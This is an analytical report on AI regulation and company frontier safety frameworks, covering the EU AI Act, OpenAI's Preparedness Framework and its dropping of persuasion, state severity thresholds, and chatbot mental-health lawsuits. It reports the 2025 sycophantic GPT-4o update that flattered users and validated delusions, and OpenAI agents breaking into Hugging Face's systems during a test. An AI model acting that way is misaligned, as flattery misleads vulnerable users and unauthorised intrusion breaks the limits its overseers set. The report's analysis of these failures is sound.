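Neither set of high-risk rules applies in December 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment company that releases its software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without the assessment that a competitor would need for software released a month later.

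The Commission designed the Act around high-risk systems and left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal, but the rules for models began to apply first. They have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Most of the Act is still about uses. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on high-risk systems and 6 on general-purpose AI.

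The omnibus did not change Annex III or the 10²⁵ presumption, but it moved the boundary in several other places. Under its rules, AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This only partly answers one of appliedAI's questions, because a program that predicts repairs must still be judged by what happens when it is wrong. A new ban on making sexualised images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026 and depends on a system's capabilities as well as its purpose.

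AI in machinery now falls under its own sector's law, as AI in cars and aircraft already did. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, so protection should not fall, but machinery specialists will do the assessment.

The AI Office gained exclusive power over many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, border control and financial institutions. If Google builds an assistant on its own model, the AI Office can usually examine both. If a small company builds a similar assistant on Google's model, a national authority supervises the assistant while the AI Office supervises the model, so each sees only part of a failure that involves both.

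If someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must now give the new provider documentation, warn it of known weaknesses and allow technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, an exception similar to the Council's from 2022.

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly bought time. This is a fair description of the high-risk tier, where the list of uses is the same and only the dates have moved substantially, but it understates the new powers of the AI Office, which affect who can investigate a harm once it appears.

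### The case for regulating uses

In its March 2023 policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government proposed regulating AI according to its use in particular applications, rather than assigning risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It argued that a chatbot that answers questions for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. It considered even a list like the EU's too crude, because AI in critical infrastructure might only be looking for scratches on a machine. Existing regulators, who know their own fields, would apply a common set of principles.

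The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this position a stronger technical argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. If a model writes a polite email asking someone to open an attachment, the email could be routine office work or the start of a fraud. Which it is depends on the attachment and the sender, and the model may have no information about either. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two cases, and a model that refused both would be useless. The defences that can tell them apart, such as email filters, operate where the harm would occur.

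### The case for regulating capabilities

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the most advanced models, for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, either in training or after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools. Developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread through open release, theft or imitation, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A regulator who waits for a harmful use may be too late to do anything about the model, so the paper proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for developers, with risk assessment before release. Markus Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code.

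Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, disputed how unexpected the capabilities are by showing that some sudden jumps come from the way researchers score a test. If a task has ten steps and counts as solved only when all ten are right, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 90% raises its success on the whole task from 0.1% to 35%. Someone who measured the steps would have seen steady progress. This weakens the claim that nobody can predict new capabilities and strengthens the case for measuring them early. The danger can still rise suddenly, however, because an attacker needs the whole task to work.

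Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for ordinary abilities that are harmful only in some settings, such as writing emails, and weaker for rare abilities. Few people can plan a sophisticated attack on a power grid. A model that can do so makes it possible for many others, none of whom will declare an intended purpose to a regulator. Email filters do not help against such an attack, and the developer may be the only party able to act in time.

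The British government moved some way towards this view within months. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* names misuse and loss of control among the risks. In February 2024 it acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose systems challenge context-based rules, and set out a case for binding duties on their developers.

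Two cases discussed earlier suggest what each approach would miss on its own. The algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal needed no advanced capability and would have been far below any computing threshold, but Annex III covers decisions about public benefits. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 involved hacking foreign organisations. No provider declares that as a purpose, so a list of uses would not have led anyone to test for it, but the Code requires providers to assess the risk of cyberattacks before they release a model.

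## Which capabilities company safety frameworks track

Several AI companies wrote rules about dangerous capabilities before the EU did. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and others promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that had kept this promise and six, including Mistral, that had not.

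In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The developer judges its own models, and it also chooses the abilities, the tests and the results that would require it to act.

### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of the company's 2023 document, tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

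OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. For example, a terrorist group might have members with some scientific training who lack the practical knowledge to produce a known pathogen. An AI model that supplied this knowledge would make attacks more likely.

OpenAI derives its capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, from the threat model. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without a human.

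OpenAI then tests the model with automated questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. If the score passes a level set in advance, the company can order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. It treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to tools.

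Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or give access only to people it trusts. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but the company's leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a committee of the board. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

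Each step depends on the one before. If OpenAI has no threat model for a harm, it sets no threshold, runs no test under the framework and is not required to add safeguards, however dangerous the harm turns out to be. The choice of capabilities therefore matters more than the quality of any single test.

Which models a company chooses to assess also matters. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week it published the framework, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

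### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI could cause severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
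- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has been set in motion.

The table applies the criteria to five harms. The ratings are this text's own analysis and not OpenAI's, and several are open to dispute.

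| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Partly | Possibly |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Yes | Partly | Only if many cases count together | Partly | Mostly not |
| Biased hiring | Doubtful | Yes | No | No | No |
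| Slow loss of human influence | Disputed | No | Possibly | Yes | Possibly irremediable |

Only biological weapons pass clearly. A released pathogen may take months to spread, but nobody can call it back.

Biased hiring is the easiest of the five to measure, because a tester can submit the same application under different names and compare the results. Biased hiring fails on severity because it causes no deaths and much of the money one applicant loses goes to another. It also isn't new, since employers discriminated long before they used software. These are reasons to leave it to employment law, and the EU's list of high-risk uses covers it.

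Emotional dependence develops in one person at a time, so whether it counts as severe depends on whether assessors add up the cases. Ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. None of the framework's three tracked categories would have led OpenAI to test for this behavior.

The slow loss of human influence, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, could be the worst harm in the table. The fifth criterion does not rule it out, because a gradual harm still qualifies if it is irremediable. But no existing test of a model shows how far a society has gone in handing over its decisions.

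OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that a risk can fail the measurability criterion and still be severe. The company removed nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list in 2025, although its own analysis suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so a commercial laboratory cannot fully study the subject. It moved these capabilities to its "Research Categories", for which it works on threat models and tests but has not yet set thresholds, and said it would consult the US government.

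Requiring all five criteria also gives assessors more chances to exclude a real danger by mistake. Suppose they wrongly fail a real danger on each criterion one time in ten, and the mistakes are independent. The danger then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of staying on the list, so the company would miss about two dangers in five. In practice the mistakes are probably related, which would lower the share missed, but a company using five criteria still needs some way to catch dangers that narrowly fail one of them. The Research Categories do this to some extent.

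The fixed date in the "net new" criterion is useful because it makes gradual increases easier to detect. If each new model made an attacker 20% more effective than the previous one did, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a large change. After five generations, the attacker would be about two and a half times as effective (1.2⁵), and a comparison with 2021 would reveal this.

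The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in Anthropic's policy and warn that such clauses tie safety to what the industry does rather than to an absolute level of risk.

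### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost. It set four levels:

| Level | What the model's content can do |
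|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper |
| High | Match a person who can change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |

In August 2024, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's text as just inside "medium". In OpenAI's tests, the model's articles were no more persuasive overall than those by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI later rated o1 and GPT-4.5 medium too. Its 2023 rules allowed it to release a model rated medium after safeguards, but not one still rated high.

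In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework, stating that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle these risks through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. The company also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling where content comes from.

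The 2025 framework dropped mass political persuasion but kept other parts of the old persuasion category. In 2023, that category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The 2025 framework mentions both within its Research Categories, as things a model might do to carry out an attack or get around its safeguards.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change looked like a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at several policy institutes, objected that persuasion can be existentially dangerous to some people, such as children or people under authoritarian governments, even when it is not dangerous to everyone. Bogen was more worried about the precedent, and thought it would be a troubling trend if companies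 gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, defended the change. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its uses are more mixed than those of helping with weapons. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found some evidence for the second point. In their study, conversations with a chatbot made people question conspiracy theories they had believed, though the same skill could also be used to convince people of such theories.

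His argument is better than the one OpenAI published. The company cited its definition of severe harm, but in 2023 it had described critical persuasion as a weapon for "controlling nation-states", and an ability of that kind could surely cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Measurability is a more convincing reason, because a test can measure how far an article moves a reader's opinion that afternoon, but not whether a million such articles would change an election. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead the company to track it again.

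The policies that replaced the category also apply later, once a model is in use. Investigators can find an influence operation that uses OpenAI's products after it has begun, but they cannot tell the company before release that its next model is twice as persuasive as the last one. After April 2025, someone was still responsible for persuasion, so it remained a visible harm, but the company no longer assigned it a risk level or set a threshold at which it would have to act.

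Persuasion came back in a limited form a year later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no levels for it, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework, which still omits persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

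### What the other companies track

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

The two companies had access to much the same research, so their definitions probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI defined severe harm with numbers and required a risk to be measurable. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 10% for how clearly it states the risk it will accept. A vague definition makes it easier to include a harm that nobody can measure well, but harder to show later that the company has broken its commitment.

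The table compares the versions that companies had published by late 2025.

| Company | Capabilities with thresholds | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Five explicit criteria |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Fixed intervals for repeating tests |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | Also explores whether a model could evade control |
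| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Counts large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophe |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Sets out steps by which someone could make a weapon |

All five companies' frameworks cover biological weapons, and none has a threshold for discrimination, emotional dependence or environmental damage. This agreement is weaker evidence that these are the right risks to track because the companies did not choose them independently. They made the same promise in Seoul and read each other's documents, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria.

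The companies differ more in how they use thresholds. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could therefore continue developing a dangerous model if a competitor's model is equally dangerous. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

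Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks all developers should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. The separation is a reasonable response to the worry that one careful company can do little if its competitors are careless, but it makes some measures depend on other companies agreeing to them.

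### How well the companies explain what they leave out

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company explains why it leaves out a known type of risk. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the matter, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 100% means its treatment of it could hardly be better.

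Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10%. The other nine companies gave almost no reason for leaving out risks such as harmful manipulation. The researchers credit OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria for including a risk, but criticise both for not explaining why the excluded risks don't meet them. This criticism of OpenAI is fair for persuasion but too harsh for nuclear weapons.

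Cohere's score of no more than 10% is also surprising, because the company says what it leaves out and why, which most of the frameworks don't do. It excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. That is a poor reason if the danger is real, since immature research may be a reason to do more of it.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They judged only what companies put in their frameworks, so a company with good private reasons for an exclusion would still score badly. But the published reason is what matters to someone who wants to know where a boundary lies.

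The results were worse on having a process for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet, with all twelve scoring between 0 and 10%. OpenAI had promised such a process in 2023, when it said it would continually look for "unknown unknowns" and add categories as they emerged. The 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of the list but has no comparable section. OpenAI still had the highest overall score for identifying risks, at only 32%.

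### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite had become urgent because, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

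In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it did not do so in time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its safeguards. It then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework.

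Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed a valuable product and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. But the 2025 framework did not yet specify the standard for Critical safeguards, so OpenAI decided what would be sufficient while preparing a particular model for release, when it was under the most pressure to find an answer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the revised framework will combine safeguards for training and for release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 document by early December.

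Its announced changes extend the framework to earlier stages of a model's life but do not add any new kind of harm to the tracked list.

### Severity floors in company policy and state law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. Its severity floor is far below OpenAI's. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's.

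| Document | People harmed | Financial damage | Must come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | "Many" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Yes |
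| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not stated |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times as high as California's for people harmed and 200 times as high for financial damage. One widely cited estimate put the largest American companies' losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $5 billion, several times California's threshold but a small fraction of OpenAI's.

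California also limits the type of event. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a model used by many hospitals failed and 60 patients died in a single incident, the deaths would exceed the floor but still fall outside the definition, because a breakdown is not one of the listed types of event.

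The requirement for a single incident excludes harm that is large only in total. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud 400,000 people of $5,000 each. Together the victims lose $2 billion, twice the floor, but in separate frauds. A court could perhaps treat one gang's campaign as a single incident, but it could hardly do the same for the work of hundreds of unconnected gangs. Meta's framework, which lists widespread economic damage from scams as a catastrophic outcome, would fit this case better.

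Lawmakers have a practical reason for such a rule. Investigators can give an incident a date, count its victims and trace its cause. Without the rule, nearly any popular product would eventually pass a fixed threshold for harm. If a billion people use a chatbot and something terrible happens to one in a million of them each year, there will be a thousand cases a year, some of which would have happened anyway. To find out how many the chatbot caused, researchers would have to compare its users with people who didn't use it. Public health researchers do this routinely, but a company's safety team has no users to study in the weeks before a release.

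SB 53 also makes a company's own promises enforceable. According to Stelling and colleagues, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less, since they cannot violate a threshold they never set.

### The case for a high floor

OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The argument has some force, because few people can judge whether a model would really help someone make a pathogen, and a laboratory study takes far longer than an automated test. If the same experts also had to assess biased hiring and bad medical advice before every release, they would have less time to assess the pathogen risk.

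Setting a high minimum severity for the harms a framework covers also makes a drastic response more credible. OpenAI's framework can require the company to stop developing a model. Managers might accept this a few times to prevent mass death, but they would soon find ways around a rule that stopped their work every month. Smaller harms are also easier to correct. A catastrophe may leave nobody able to learn from it, but after a smaller harm victims can sue, regulators can order changes, and the company can withdraw a bad update.

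But a floor on severity doesn't account for likelihood. Suppose one danger has a 50% chance of killing 800 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 5,000. The expected number of deaths is 400 for the first and 50 for the second, yet only the second meets a floor of "thousands". Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. Someone most concerned about the worst outcomes could still reasonably prioritize the second danger, but should know how likely each one is.

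The argument also depends on someone else dealing with the risks that fall below the threshold. Courts and employment regulators have decades of experience with biased hiring, but in April 2025 there was hardly anyone outside the companies to deal with emotional dependence on a chatbot.

A company could keep a high severity threshold for decisions to halt development and a lower one for what it tests and reports. OpenAI has moved partway towards this because of the law. Its Frontier Governance Framework counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people would exceed that threshold but fall below the one in its Preparedness Framework.

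## Emotional dependence on chatbots and sexualised images made with Grok

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users and go along with their delusions. In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children, many of which appeared publicly on X. Both harms affected people one at a time, through general-purpose products, so a risk assessment limited to harms above a minimum severity, or to a list of high-risk uses, would probably have missed them.

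### How the flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model told people what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

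OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what had happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

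An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. OpenAI has not published the real ones.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Switching from the first weights to the second makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the honest one, although neither signal's score for either answer has changed.

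OpenAI had tested the changes to feedback, memory and training data separately, and each had looked like an improvement. It then ran automated tests of the combined model on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff tried the model, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product.

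The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the new training signal, which was whether people approved of an answer when they read it. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for users, so OpenAI could learn little about sycophancy from the result.

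Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It admitted that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". Its rules for model behaviour already prohibited sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made any of this work a condition of release. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely.

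### Would the persuasion category have caught it?

OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. Georgetown Law lists that decision among several that worried safety experts in the preceding months. It is unclear whether the old category would have prevented the mistake.

OpenAI's persuasion tests probably would not have stopped the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. They measured how well a model could change people's opinions, mostly on political topics. A sycophantic model changes its answers to suit the opinions people already have, and it can become far more flattering without getting better at changing those opinions. GPT-4o's persuasion rating was also too low to stop a release under the old rules. In addition, OpenAI reserved its severe-risk tests for models that might be at the frontier, and this update changed the personality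 of a model almost a year old.

Agreement can reasonably be seen as a form of persuasion, because someone who half suspects the neighbours of spying may be certain of it after an evening with a chatbot that takes the suspicion seriously. A test of how much more firmly people hold their own beliefs after a long conversation might have revealed the problem. A team responsible for persuasion might eventually have built one, but it would have been a new test, and the old thresholds did not define what result should stop a release.

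### How many people show signs of distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often worrying conversations occur. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, converts the first two percentages below into numbers of people. The third conversion uses the same method.

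| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows cannot be added together. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.07% of users, and more than two in five of those will be false alarms. A detector that misses most real cases could produce the same figure.

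The figures show that a very large number of vulnerable people were talking to ChatGPT, and that its answers to them mattered. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic for other reasons.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. (It already tested answers about suicide and self-harm.) OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results, as the share of answers that did not break the company's rules:

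| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI released the August model before either test existed and scored it afterwards. The apparently enormous improvement was on tests that OpenAI had built around cases in which its existing models did badly. Almost any different model would do somewhat better on questions chosen because the old one got them wrong. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Their comparison used a different baseline and different conversations, so its results are not directly comparable with the test scores. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

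Companies need to test long conversations separately, because tests of short exchanges will miss a failure that develops over weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on, and that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked. By October it had built a set of difficult long conversations, on which it estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable.

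### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to MLex's case summary, *OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and caused his death, and that the company failed to warn users. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so that update cannot have been responsible. The case concerns GPT-4o's behaviour over many months, which withdrawing one version did not resolve.

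In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a court filing that covered eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 1 December the number of coordinated lawsuits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

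The family in that headline lost a 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Two other people they represent say they developed psychosis after months of use and are now recovering. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a judge in a separate federal case has allowed claims over a murder-suicide to proceed alongside a similar state case.

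Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated people to keep them using ChatGPT. The post-mortem partly supports the claim that OpenAI put too much weight on what pleased users, but it describes a mistake, so the states will need more evidence to prove a deliberate plan.

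These are allegations, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the coordinated litigation could last for years. But the cases may uncover internal documents about what OpenAI knew and when, which no outside researcher has been able to see.

### Do chatbots cause the harm?

People who are becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill, or the chatbot may make their illness worse, or it may cause an illness they would not otherwise have had. There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can make some people worse, but much less evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would have stayed well.

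*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 mostly from relatives and partners. The researchers judged that 102 cases involved delusions and found that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of these. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious. Only 5.9% of the 185 reports mentioned previous psychosis, but some people may have had an undiagnosed illness, so this figure is weak evidence that chatbots endanger people with no such history. The survey had no comparison group and recruited people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so it cannot show how common the harm is or what caused it.

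A review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* was more cautious. Statement's *Scientists warn chatbots may deepen psychosis* (2026) quotes the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, of King's College London, as saying that chatbots worsen existing problems, most clearly delusions of grandeur, but that nobody yet knows whether they can trigger a new psychosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, also found the evidence limited, with small samples and no long-term studies.

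Experiments can at least show how the models behave. PsyPost describes a study in which researchers gave 79 prompts reflecting five symptoms of psychosis to three versions of ChatGPT and found inappropriate answers, particularly from the free version. The study supports one step in the causal argument, that a chatbot may affirm a delusion, but it does not show what happens to the person afterwards.

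In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week trial of nearly a thousand people. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not how long people talked, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

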